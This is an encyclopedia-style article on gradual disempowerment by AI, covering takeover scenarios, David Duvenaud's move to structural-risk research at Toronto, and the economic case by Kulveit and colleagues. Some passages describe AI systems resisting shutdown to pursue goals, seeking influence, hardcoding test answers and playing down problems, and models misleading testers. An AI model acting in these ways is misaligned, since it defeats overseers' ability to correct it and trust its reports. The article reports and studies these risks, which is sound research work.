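# Gradual disempowerment and post-AGI equilibria: the University of Toronto's part in the debate

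## Two ways people could lose control to AI

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over society that builds up as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in work, government and culture, without any coordinated seizure of power. It is one of two broad ways people might lose control of their future to AI. The better-known one is takeover, a relatively sudden seizure of control by AI systems acting against human wishes, and most research on the safety of advanced AI developed around it. The name "gradual disempowerment" dates from 2025, but writers had described versions of the idea since at least 2002. Those versions differ on whether anything has to be wrong with the AI systems themselves, which is an important question in the later debate.

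### The basic terms

Both accounts usually assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do it. A program that beats everyone at chess falls far short of this. A system that could keep a firm's accounts, argue its tax case and redesign its products, each as well as a good professional, would be a fair candidate. "Superintelligence" usually means something well beyond the best human minds. Some surveys of AI researchers have used an economic threshold instead. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, quote one from 2016 that set it at the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The price condition matters for much of what follows, because an employer has little reason to replace a person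 with a machine that does the same job at a higher price.

An AI system's principal is the person or body whose wishes it is supposed to carry out. If a hospital buys software to schedule appointments, the principal is the hospital, not the patients. Critch and Krueger treat an institution as a single principal when its members agree well enough that the AI system can deal with it as one person. They leave open how to tell when members agree well enough.

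Single-system alignment means making one AI system do what its developer or user wants. It fails when, for example, a programmer asks for code that passes a set of tests and the system writes the expected answers into the code. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes this as routine in current systems, along with training on the test data and playing down problems. Scheduling software that gives the best slots to the most profitable patients, as its user wants, is aligned in this sense even if other patients object.

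An existential catastrophe is a disaster from which humanity's prospects never recover. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) counts both the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By that standard, a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. A repressive world government that nobody could ever remove would qualify even if everyone stayed alive. Accounts of a slow loss of control to AI rely heavily on this second kind of case.

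### Takeover

Bostrom gave a short example of a badly programmed superintelligence. Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a computer to find the answer, killing everyone, including the person who posed the problem.

The theory behind such stories came a decade later, when Bostrom (2012) defended two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a more intelligent machine need not have better goals. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, many of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for achieving very different final goals.

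Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, explains the reasoning with the field's standard example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It acts to stop people from switching it off, since they might do so and that would mean fewer paperclips. Human bodies also contain material it could use. More computing power lets it make better plans, which bring in more computing power, and people become less able to intervene with each round. The danger comes from the machine's goal and from its having become too powerful for anyone to correct, and doesn't require malice or faulty reasoning.

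If that is the danger, the obvious remedy is single-system alignment. Critch and Krueger observed in 2020 that most of the technical literature on catastrophic AI risk dealt with one human delegating to one AI system. They saw reasons for this focus. Getting a machine to do what even one person wants was still hard in many domains, and it would be fair to say that any AI system that wiped out humanity "did not do what humans would have wanted".

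### Slow loss through competition

The slower route does not obviously require an AI system that escapes human control, as a takeover does. A haulage firm might let software plan its routes, then hire its drivers, then negotiate its contracts, because rivals that already do so are undercutting it. Each step is profitable, and nobody seizes control. If the same thing happens across an economy, the people nominally in charge may have little left to decide.

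Bostrom also covered this possibility when he sorted existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The mathematical superintelligence is a bang. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation arises but then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have vanished or survive only as a tiny fraction of what was possible. An appendix explains how this could happen. Human evolution is slow because human generations are long, but machine intelligences and "uploads" (human minds transferred to computers) could copy themselves almost at once, so competition among them would change the population quickly. Agents that devoted resources to unproductive activities they enjoyed, which Bostrom calls hobbies, would fall behind agents that didn't.

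If property rights are enforced almost perfectly, the hobbyists keep what they own, though their share of the total shrinks. Otherwise they lose their possessions too and die out. A society could protect them by taxing everyone else, but it would then fall behind societies that did not. Bostrom concluded that the only way to avoid this might be a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a democratic world government.

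Selection causes the loss in this story. Misalignment plays no part, because the agents work for themselves and have no principal to disobey. Bostrom offered the chain as a "suggestive narrative" and did not claim it was rigorous. A sceptic might question the step where productive activities diverge from valued ones, since Bostrom admits that play presumably evolved because it was useful. He answers only that nothing guarantees that useful activities will also be valued ones in future.

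The alignment researcher Paul Christiano brought the idea closer to existing technology. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) told a two-part story that departs from the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. The first part starts from the observation that trial and error works well on goals that can be measured over a short time, such as persuading a voter, but badly on goals such as helping that voter find out which candidate would bring about the society he wants. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the gap between the two kinds of goal. In this story, police forces drive down reported crime, eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors try to change the world with the profits from their increasingly profitable companies, and their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have.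 People notice and fix the measures for a while, but the system eventually becomes too complex for human reasoning to repair, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. States that try to slow this process fall behind economically and militarily.

In the second part, training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems are hard to weed out because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They behave usefully until a shock, perhaps a war or a cyberattack, sets off failures across many automated systems at once, and people cannot recover. Christiano's slow decline can therefore end in something much like a takeover. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he also describes AI systems taking over a world in which very few humans still understand the most important domains. One commenter on the 2019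 post thought its wording hid the possibility of a takeover, and that readers would imagine a future without robot armies when AI systems with bad goals would in fact end up controlling the armies that mattered.

The AI systems in both parts are misaligned. Christiano presents these scenarios as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment" (roughly, getting AI to try to do what its operators want). In the same discussion, he classed other dangers, such as groups of people using AI to build badly conceived utopias, as different problems. He agreed that AI would bring many risks besides the ones he had described, but did not say how large they would be if intent alignment succeeded.

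Critch and Krueger started from roughly that point. If someone finds a way for one person to delegate reliably to one powerful system, other people will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and rival laboratories will want to reproduce it. Soon there will be many systems serving many principals, and how they behave together is a separate matter from how each behaves alone. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' stock-trading programs interacted to produce one of the most dramatic events in financial market history.

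In their version of slow loss, companies come to run without people. Idealists might found the first ones to make finance or supply chains more transparent or efficient. Others follow in mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the rest with raw materials. If these companies can together sustain and expand an economy with no human input, people have nothing left to trade and lose their leverage over it. The economy's side effects then become dangerous, because it has no commercial reason to preserve the conditions people need to survive. Humans need breathable air, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can operate under the ocean or on Mars.

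Competition drives this loss, and the lack of any single body responsible for the outcome contributes to it. Each company may be doing exactly what its founders intended, but Critch and Krueger would call the machine economy as a whole misaligned, because they judge alignment by whether humanity can survive. They declined to predict whether people would coordinate in time. As a reason for hope, they cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which came only 14 years after the scientific discovery. They also cited the First World War, when military technology had advanced faster than the thinking of the people using it, as a reason for concern.

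Three years later Critch returned to the self-sufficient machine economy with Stuart Russell, a colleague at Berkeley. In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) called it the "production web" and described how it could arise. In their story, software firms sell assistants that help managers make decisions. Managers find that the assistants can do nearly all of their work, and within a few years software and robots can do almost any job. Life improves in most countries, goods get cheaper, and most workers who lose their jobs get generous severance pay. Firms that insist on keeping people cannot match the prices of automated rivals, so they automate or close. Then automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing begin trading mainly with one another, because automated companies close deals faster. Eventually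 their boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone is sure, people depend on these companies for basic needs and cannot stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen are being depleted.

It is hard to say whether the AI in this story is misaligned. The assistants help their users at first. The companies' objectives are a blend of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders, so in one sense the training worked. Critch and Russell still describe those objectives as misaligned with humanity's long-term well-being, and the networks that store them are too opaque for anyone to inspect. A reader who thinks single-system alignment is enough could reply that better alignment would have prevented the loss of control, because software that truly served the boards would have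 told them what was going on. Critch and Russell claim more broadly that harm can also come from interactions among many systems, or from misuse of systems that are "aligned". The production web is a coherent story of how people could lose control, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, then contrasted the fast and slow routes in general terms. On her "decisive" hypothesis, existential risk from AI lies in abrupt, large-scale events. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She illustrates the second hypothesis with an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fabricated video and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, and surveillance is everywhere. A cyberattack then blacks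 out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders any common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

In this scenario, people lose control through many separate harms that make one another worse. Some come from faulty AI systems, and others from systems that work as criminals or governments intend. The scenario therefore depends little on whether AI is aligned, and it does not require superintelligence. Kasirzadeh's account also differs from the others because it ends with society breaking down, whereas the production web runs smoothly without needing people. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that none was as interconnected as the present one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that the society she describes slides towards disaster without meaningful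 opposition, because all the feedback in her scenario makes matters worse. This criticism seems largely fair, although her diagram of the process allows for temporary recoveries.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gave the slow route its present name and extended it from the economy to states and culture. Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague wrote it with Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger (who had earlier written with Critch) and David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto machine learning professor who had led an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic. They argue that society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system successfully pursues the goals it has been given. Their readers disagree about what could still go wrong if each AI does what its principal wants.

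## David Duvenaud's move from Anthropic to structural risk, and the Toronto chairs

Duvenaud had spent most of his career on the mathematics of machine learning before he began asking what would happen to society if alignment worked. He finished a doctorate at Cambridge in 2014, spent two years at Harvard and joined the University of Toronto in July 2016, according to his CV. A year later he helped found the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in the same city.

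Much of Duvenaud's early work was on generative models, which learn from a set of examples to produce new ones. He worked with chemists on models that train on known molecules and can then propose molecules nobody has made. His best-known paper, written with three co-authors, introduced neural ordinary differential equations. Many deep networks process their input in a fixed number of steps, each of which adds a learned correction to the network's internal state h, so that h(t+1) = h(t) + f(h(t), t). As the steps become smaller and more numerous, the rule approaches a differential equation, dh/dt = f(h(t), t). Training adjusts f, and a standard numerical solver computes the final state. This approach suits anything that changes continuously, such as a patient's condition between hospital visits. The paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2018, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

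*David Duvenaud wins CS-Can*, a University of Toronto notice of a later award, dates his turn to AI safety to 2022. He had shown some interest earlier, giving talks at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in 2014 and 2015 and helping to organise a NeurIPS workshop on aligned AI in 2017. His first safety project after the turn was a set of protocols that would let a company prove claims about a model's training data to a regulator.

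Duvenaud worked full-time at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024, where he led a team of five called Alignment Evaluations. The team built tests that the company needed for its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on how it will test and restrain more capable models. Broadly, the team tested for deception, coordination, and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. He also worked on research into jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and sabotage, and co-wrote a study showing that human feedback can teach models to tell people what they want to hear.

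Duvenaud's work at Anthropic was on aligning single systems, including the possibility that a model might mislead the people testing it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which came out three months after he left, is about what could go wrong even without such deception. The short gap suggests he was already thinking about the second problem while still working on the first.

Duvenaud now works mainly on "civilizational alignment". His mentor page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, uses this term for working out what it would take to keep states and institutions aligned with human interests after AGI (*David Duvenaud*). Researchers often call the wider field structural risk, meaning danger that comes from incentives and institutions rather than from a single faulty system or malicious user.

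### His reasons for the change

Duvenaud has explained his interest most fully to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said it began partly when he asked people at different AI companies how an aligned AGI, if they succeeded in building one, would come to run a country or the world. He thought it more likely that the government would ask for a version that never refused its orders, and that the company would end up aligning its AI to the government one way or another. In that case, successful alignment would make the system more obedient, but politics would determine whom it obeyed.

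He also thinks too few people work on the problem. He told Wiblin that the world still invests far too little, in absolute terms, in ordinary research on losing control of AI. The question of how to align a civilisation gets even less relative to its importance, he said, but it is "way harder to make progress on". He added that in one sense it isn't neglected at all, because nobody is against better institutions. He thinks the neglected work is designing institutions that use language models as tools, on the assumption that the choice is between a good future and a bad one rather than between slightly better and slightly worse policies.

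Duvenaud's remarks about AI companies help explain why he pursues this at a university. He said the problem was basically beyond the scope of any single company, though companies could help people see it coming by publishing data on how their models are used. A company's safety commitments deal with acute catastrophes, and he couldn't see what a company was supposed to do about, say, everyone acquiring an AI girlfriend or boyfriend. He also said tenure was serving its purpose by letting him work on "some crazy direction that most people disagree with" and in which he might have no particular expertise.

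These are reasons for taking up the subject, not for leaving Anthropic, and he may not have needed a reason to leave, because the job was a sabbatical. He told Wiblin that he is still very worried about the older problem, and since 2025 he has advised Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and LawZero, a safety organisation founded by the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He criticised Anthropic while discussing a start-up that he advised. He said the start-up would be good for the world in the way that Anthropic is, as the more careful competitor, and bad in the same way, because it would do almost the same thing as its rivals and create many of the same long-run dangers.

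Few of his colleagues have followed him. Duvenaud described an "evaporative cooling" in which the Toronto researchers who expected AGI soon had left for companies. Jimmy Ba co-founded xAI, and several of Duvenaud's former students went to Anthropic, xAI and Google. In his view, those who stayed in machine learning at the university are largely dismissive, and he said he hears much the same from philosophers, statisticians and economists. People who have long worked with AI and find it harder to make autonomous than he expects could say instead that the companies attracted the credulous, though AI's progress since he spoke has made that harder to defend.

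### The institute and its two chairs

The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society brings the university's computer scientists together with lawyers, economists and philosophers to study the effects of new technology. It began in 2019 with a $100 million gift from the business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Schwartz Reisman Institute appoints inaugural director* (2019) reported that the gift was the largest in the university's history and that part of it would go towards a new building. Meric Gertler, then the university's president, said the institute would study how technology affects society and how policy, politics and culture could direct technology towards social ends.

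Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law with a doctorate in economics, was the first director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute and the first holder of the Schwartz Reisman Chair. She hoped that scholars would find unexpected connections across fields, and gave the example of an art historian's lecture on Gothic buildings. Much of the knowledge needed to build them was in the masters' practice rather than their drawings, and it was lost when they stopped building. Hadfield saw a parallel with how economies pass on knowledge.

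She stepped down as director in December 2023, and her five-year term as chair ended in June 2024. The institute then split her chair into two. Duvenaud and Roger Grosse, another Toronto computer scientist who studies how to make deep learning systems safe, took the chairs for five years, and David Lie, a computer security specialist, became director for four. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024) gives 1 July 2024 as the start date for all three. Both new chairs were working with Anthropic at the time, and Duvenaud held his university post in AI safety alongside his Anthropic job for about three months.

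His CV and his department list him as the institute's co-chair, while LawZero's *David Duvenaud* and the Canadian government's biography of him list him as co-director. "Co-chair" is the better description, provided that it means one of two people who hold a named professorship, because the institute's only director is Lie. The CV also lists the award as the "Inaugural" Schwartz Reisman Chair, although Hadfield had held that chair since 2019.

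The CV lists the chair at 500,000 Canadian dollars, which would come to 100,000 a year if it covers the whole term. In the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, Lie described the chairs' role as helping to set the institute's research agenda and sharing its findings with the public. Neither announcement ties the chairs to a particular topic. Lie wanted the university to be the main place for AI safety research in Canada, and perhaps in the world. Duvenaud imagined the institute as a "centre of gravity" that would host visitors and bring in people from law and economics, so that it would have credible advice ready when governments had to make decisions about AI.

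The institute replaced an expert on law and economics with two specialists in machine learning, yet within seven months one of them was an author of a paper about economies, states and cultures. There is little sign that the institute planned this. When it appointed him, it described his work as designing tests and remedies for "possible catastrophic misalignment of future AI models", which is the problem of AI takeover.

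It supported the new work mostly by giving him time, money and an audience. It backed the first of his workshops on life after AGI, invited him to speak at its 2025 conference and promoted his writing on its website. This help was useful, but most of it came after he and his co-authors had made the argument.

### Who contributed what

Duvenaud is the last of six authors listed on *Gradual Disempowerment*. Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas are equal first authors. In machine learning, the first authors have usually done most of the work, and the last is often the most senior. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Position* (2025), the peer-reviewed version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, lists the names in the same order. None of the other five was at Toronto. Kulveit was in Prague, Nora Ammann in London and David Krueger in Montreal.

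Duvenaud has been fairly open about who had which idea, which author order can't show. When Wiblin said that the section on culture seemed the most original of the paper's three main parts, Duvenaud credited Kulveit, who he said had pushed for that argument and developed it. Wiblin also asked about a "Gradual Disempowerment Index", an attempt to turn the thesis into concrete questions that forecasters could bet on. Duvenaud said he wasn't doing much of that work and credited it to Kulveit, Deger Turan (another co-author) and others.

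He did explain why it was difficult. He had once suggested that a steep fall in sexually transmitted disease might be a warning sign, since it could mean that people had become too isolated and socially inept to meet, but such a fall could also be a public health success. He compared people after AGI to a turkey that takes each day's feeding as further evidence that the farmer is on its side.

In one technical project, Duvenaud and a few others, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, set out to train a language model only on text written before 1930. They could then use it to estimate the likelihood of newspaper headlines from 1940, refine their prompts, and apply the same method to a present-day model to forecast the 2030s. Wiblin pointed out that another guest, Carl Shulman, had proposed something similar on the same podcast. The method would let researchers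 check long-range forecasts against history before relying on them.

Several things can spoil the test. Later text gets into the old collections, often because somebody misdated it. A question can also give away its answer, because people looking back mostly ask about things that happened. Duvenaud's example was a visitor from the future asking whether he is worried about Lithuania invading Canada, a question that would itself make him worry. Having the model write whole headlines avoids this, but then its score can depend on trivia such as whether it guesses a future president's nickname. The model came out in 2026 as *talkie*, with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Duvenaud admitted to Wiblin that his greatest fear was spending his time on enjoyable technical problems like this one "instead of the problems that matter".

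The collaboration also continued after the paper. Douglas and Duvenaud co-authored the research behind Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), which covered 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models, and both worked with Kulveit on a 2026 paper about the identity of AI systems. The work at Toronto extends a little beyond computer science, since Morgan MacInnes in political science has examined whether competition would stop states from changing course. On this evidence, Kulveit and Douglas deserve the largest share of the credit for the original argument. Toronto contributed more to what came afterwards, especially by making the argument known outside the field.

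### Taking the argument to the public

Duvenaud put the case to general readers in a *Guardian* essay in May 2025, which the paper's weekly edition reprinted. Duvenaud (2025) begins *Will AI make us obsolete?* by noting that most big AI laboratories have a team working on how rogue AIs might escape supervision or conspire against people. He then describes a "more mundane" way of losing control, in which people become obsolete. At first this would look like an ordinary bad job market. Friends would lose their jobs and struggle to find new ones, companies would stop hiring because next year's AI workers will be better, and those still employed would spend more and more of the day accepting an AI assistant's suggestions.

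The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* lists the essay's four recommendations: tracking AI's influence, regulating it, strengthening people's ability to organise and speak up for themselves, and learning how to steer civilisation. The first three are fairly conventional policies. The last is a research programme, more or less the one Duvenaud had just taken up, and by including it he was in effect admitting that he didn't yet know the full answer.

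An essay in *The Economist* followed in September 2025, on whether democracy could survive the end of human employment, and there were many podcasts, including the *New York Times*'s *Hard Fork* in May 2026. People are most likely to quote Duvenaud's interview with Wiblin, because when asked how likely he thought "doom" was, he said 70% to 80%. The podcast appeared in January 2026, but he seems to have recorded it the previous summer, since he describes President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" as a few weeks old.

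Duvenaud's number covers both sudden and gradual routes, not gradual disempowerment alone. Wiblin had asked him to divide the risk between the two, but he gave a single figure. In the future he considers most likely, they happen in sequence. People gradually lose their connection to the state, perhaps until machines run much of the military, and then something faster, such as a coup or an AI takeover, completes their disempowerment.

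Duvenaud defines doom as the destruction by 2100 of almost everything he values. People might not be literally dead. They might, for example, survive only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. He would also count most futures in which more competitive beings replace humanity, even fairly interesting ones, because he and his family would be gone. Wiblin asked what the probability of doom would be for someone content with a lively future full of intelligent beings with strange tastes. Duvenaud said perhaps 5% or 10%, mostly because a single lasting power might impose the wrong values on everyone.

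So two people who expected the same future could give estimates that differed by a factor of about ten, depending on how they felt about being replaced. The rest of the estimate depends on his expectation that competition will defeat any attempt to control it. He called his intuitions on that question very weak and said that nobody should take his answer very seriously. The 70% to 80% sincerely reflects how worried he is, but it is a poor basis for a forecast.

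He has also tried to get other people working on the problem. At MATS he and his co-authors worked with a junior researcher, Gideon Futerman, on a more detailed account of how people could lose control even with aligned AGI. Futerman was trying to construct a scenario in which people could still switch off or change the AI, yet still create institutions that do not serve them. Duvenaud told Wiblin that there should be a lot more work of this kind, and that he and his colleagues had only just begun.

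Workshop Labs, the start-up he advised, was a commercial attempt to solve the same problem. It planned to give each customer a private AI assistant, trained on their own data, that could do some of their work and earn wages for them. Duvenaud liked the idea of people owning their own replacements. But he agreed with Wiblin that such data would become roughly worthless in the long run, and he worried that helping everyone automate themselves might speed up the race. His role ended in March 2026, and another AI company, Thinking Machines, bought the firm.

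In early 2025 the Canadian government set up a Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group under Bengio, and Duvenaud and Lie became members. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported that the government was also filling its older AI council with prominent industry executives, so that one body would advise on the technology's risks and the other on getting people to use it. The terms of reference in the Government of Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* provide for unpaid two-year appointments and a meeting every six to eight weeks, usually by video. Members advise the industry minister and the country's AI safety institute on research, emerging risks and standards. This remit is broad enough to include gradual disempowerment, though the terms do not mention it.

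As a member, he can advise but not make decisions, and the department must approve any report before the group publishes it. He is also an unusual choice of government adviser. He told Wiblin that he was "reflexively fearful of the government" and expected states to use the danger of AI-designed bioweapons to justify excessive control over everyone else's AI.

By October 2026 the idea had reached American network news. CBS News's *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) reported that researchers thought the time to prepare for gradual disempowerment was now, and quoted one who called it "a civilization-scale problem". Twenty-one months after the paper and more than a year after the *Guardian* essay, the headline writer still assumed that most readers had not heard of the idea.

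## The case that institutions serve people only while they need them

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because none of them can run without people. They call these societal systems, meaning large structures that people act in and that shape people's lives in return. If AI can do the human part of the work better or more cheaply, much of the reason for serving people goes away, without anyone intending it.

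"Gradual Disempowerment" defines a societal system as aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. Alignment is explicit when people deliberately steer the system, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. It is implicit when the system serves people because it needs their labour, thought or cooperation to function.

The paper uses coffee as an example. If enough people want coffee and can pay for it, somebody will find it profitable to grow, roast and sell it. Buyers are explicitly steering the economy through their purchases. Coffee production also needs pickers, drivers and baristas, so employers have to offer wages and conditions that these workers will accept. Even an employer who cares nothing for baristas has to do this, which makes the alignment implicit. If machines grow, ship and brew the coffee, nobody needs to keep the barista content. The barista also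 loses the wages that would have paid for coffee, so explicit steering weakens too.

The two kinds of alignment overlap. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers. Much of the explicit control that people have over institutions may depend on the same kind of need, so people could lose that control too if institutions stopped needing them.

### The argument in six claims

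Kulveit and colleagues make six claims, the last of which also contains their conclusion. In condensed form, with the kind of support that each one has, they are:

1. People take part in large societal systems that mostly give them what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. The first half rests on data, such as the more than doubling of world life expectancy since 1900. The second rests on history, which has many cases of states and ideologies turning on people.
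2. People keep these systems aligned both explicitly and implicitly. Data can show how much an economy relies on people today. How much of their good treatment comes from that reliance is an inference from history.
3. If the systems rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of alignment weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want. The support is historical analogy, mainly with states that live on oil.
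4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Current examples are easy to find, but it is conjecture that more capable AI would make matters worse on balance.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the rest. There is good evidence that money, politics and culture influence one another, but only conjecture that their combined effect would defeat attempts at repair.
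6. If the systems become misaligned together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. This is conjecture.

Conclusion: with enough disempowerment, people might be unable even to feed and protect themselves, and that would be an existential catastrophe.

These claims describe what would happen if societal systems came to rely less on people, but do not establish that they will. The paper's case for that comes mostly from its discussion of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues also say that implicit alignment is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That is a fair explanation, but it also means that nobody has been able to test the central idea directly.

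### The economy

The economic argument uses two figures for the United States. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces in a year), and workers receive about 60% of it. The first figure roughly indicates how much people's choices direct production, and the second roughly indicates how much production depends on people's work. The two are closely connected because most households earn the money they spend.

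Kulveit and colleagues described labour's share as remarkably stable, which no longer looks right. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a narrower measure, which covers only businesses outside farming and is not directly comparable with the 60%. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, put this share at 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, down from 65% in the early 1950s. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives 52.8% for the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, compared with 63.9% in early 2000. The share fell by about another 0.7% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

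This decline shows that labour's share can fall a long way, but AI probably explains little of it. The bureau's index, which sets 2017 at 100, was about 94.4 in the second quarter of 2026, so the share in 2017 must have been about 56%. That means around 70% of the fall since 2000 had happened by 2017, years before any chatbot could do office work.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and displaced workers could usually move to work that needed judgement or conversation. AGI could do that work too. Kulveit and colleagues identify four pressures that would push employers to use it: competition, the ease of scaling software, slow regulation, and less investment in human skills.

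Competition works as it does in Critch and Russell's production web, where firms that keep people lose out to automated rivals. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this would hold even if everybody in the civilisation loved humans and wanted to empower them. Putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would come to look irresponsible, like letting a child operate while visiting a parent's workplace.

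Software is also far easier to scale than a workforce. Training another surgeon takes more than a decade, but a hospital can run another copy of a program as soon as it has the computers. Regulators tend to move more slowly than the companies they regulate, so AI may be widely used for a job before anyone has decided whether it should be.

Investment in human skills could fall before machines can do the work. A student who expects AI to read medical scans within ten years may decide not to become a radiologist, and a hospital that expects the same may stop paying for training. The resulting shortage of radiologists gives the hospital another reason to automate. Duvenaud expects investors to reason similarly about universities and other institutions that develop human skills, once machines offer a better return.

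Economists usually reply to fears of mass unemployment that even if machines are better than people at everything, their lead will be larger at some tasks than at others. It should therefore still pay to use machines where their lead is largest and hire people for the rest at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but says that hiring people has costs besides their wages, such as supervising them and correcting their mistakes, and that these can exceed what the work is worth. Employers would not want most 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, he said, and hiring them is also illegal. Wiblin added that the wage could be less than it costs to feed a person.

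Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examined the wage question with a mathematical model, which Kulveit and colleagues cite. It treats all work as a large collection of small tasks that differ in complexity. People can do every task, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is of limited use without the others. In the authors' main simulations, and for as long as labour is scarce, output is

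Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

Here Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the stock of machines and other capital, L is the amount of labour, and A is overall productivity. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. Automation raises it by making the whole economy more productive, and lowers it by crowding people into fewer tasks. With Korinek and Suh's starting values (A = 0.5, K = 4.6 and L = 1) and the stock of capital held fixed, the formula gives these wages:

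| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.94 |
| 58% | 1.42 |
| 70% | 1.17 |
| 75% | 0.92 |
| just over 82% | 0.50 |

In the model, the wage peaks when machines can do a little over half the tasks. When they can do 82%, it is back where it began, although people are still needed for nearly a fifth of the tasks. There are now more workers than those tasks can usefully employ, so some do work that machines also do, and competition holds everyone's wage to what a machine would cost for the same work. The wage then stays at 0.50 however much more machines can do.

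In reality the stock of capital would grow, and this helps workers, because more machines make the tasks that only people can do more valuable. The outcome therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise indefinitely. When machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, after which output grows by 18% a year. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, and wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year.

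Wages can keep rising if automation is slow enough and people never run out of harder tasks. With the paper's numbers, "slow enough" means automating less than about 18% of the remaining tasks a year, and the rate in its gentle scenario is 1%. But when the model includes a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages in the gentle scenario peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

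This is a model, not evidence of what will happen, and it supports only part of the argument. Korinek and Suh assume a single representative household that owns all the capital and supplies all the labour. When its wages collapse, its returns on capital rise, and it ends up richer. People who own no capital would see their wages collapse without receiving those returns. So the model gives good reason to think that wages could fall well before AI can do everything. But whether people would become poor or lose influence depends on who owns the machines and whether the owners can keep them.

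Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that people stay well off in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. For example, people might have comfortable homes and cheap goods while companies trade mostly with one another in markets that people neither understand nor affect. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms, perhaps because machine-run firms outbid them for land and energy.

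Duvenaud's historical comparison for the first is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Its members owned the land, had political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they largely missed out on the new wealth. He told 80,000 Hours that, as far as he understood, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms in a much richer country. He pointed out that ordinary investors could not buy shares in AI companies such as Anthropic, which were then private. Anthropic has since gone public, but by then it was worth well over a trillion dollars.

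He thinks absolute disempowerment would come later. People might live in great luxury for a long time while the machine economy kept doubling, until land, power or some other basic resource became scarce. An acre owned by one family could then support perhaps millions of digital minds, and keeping it for the family might look selfish. Property taxes already push some older people out of houses larger than they need, and a similar tax could legally force the family off its acre.

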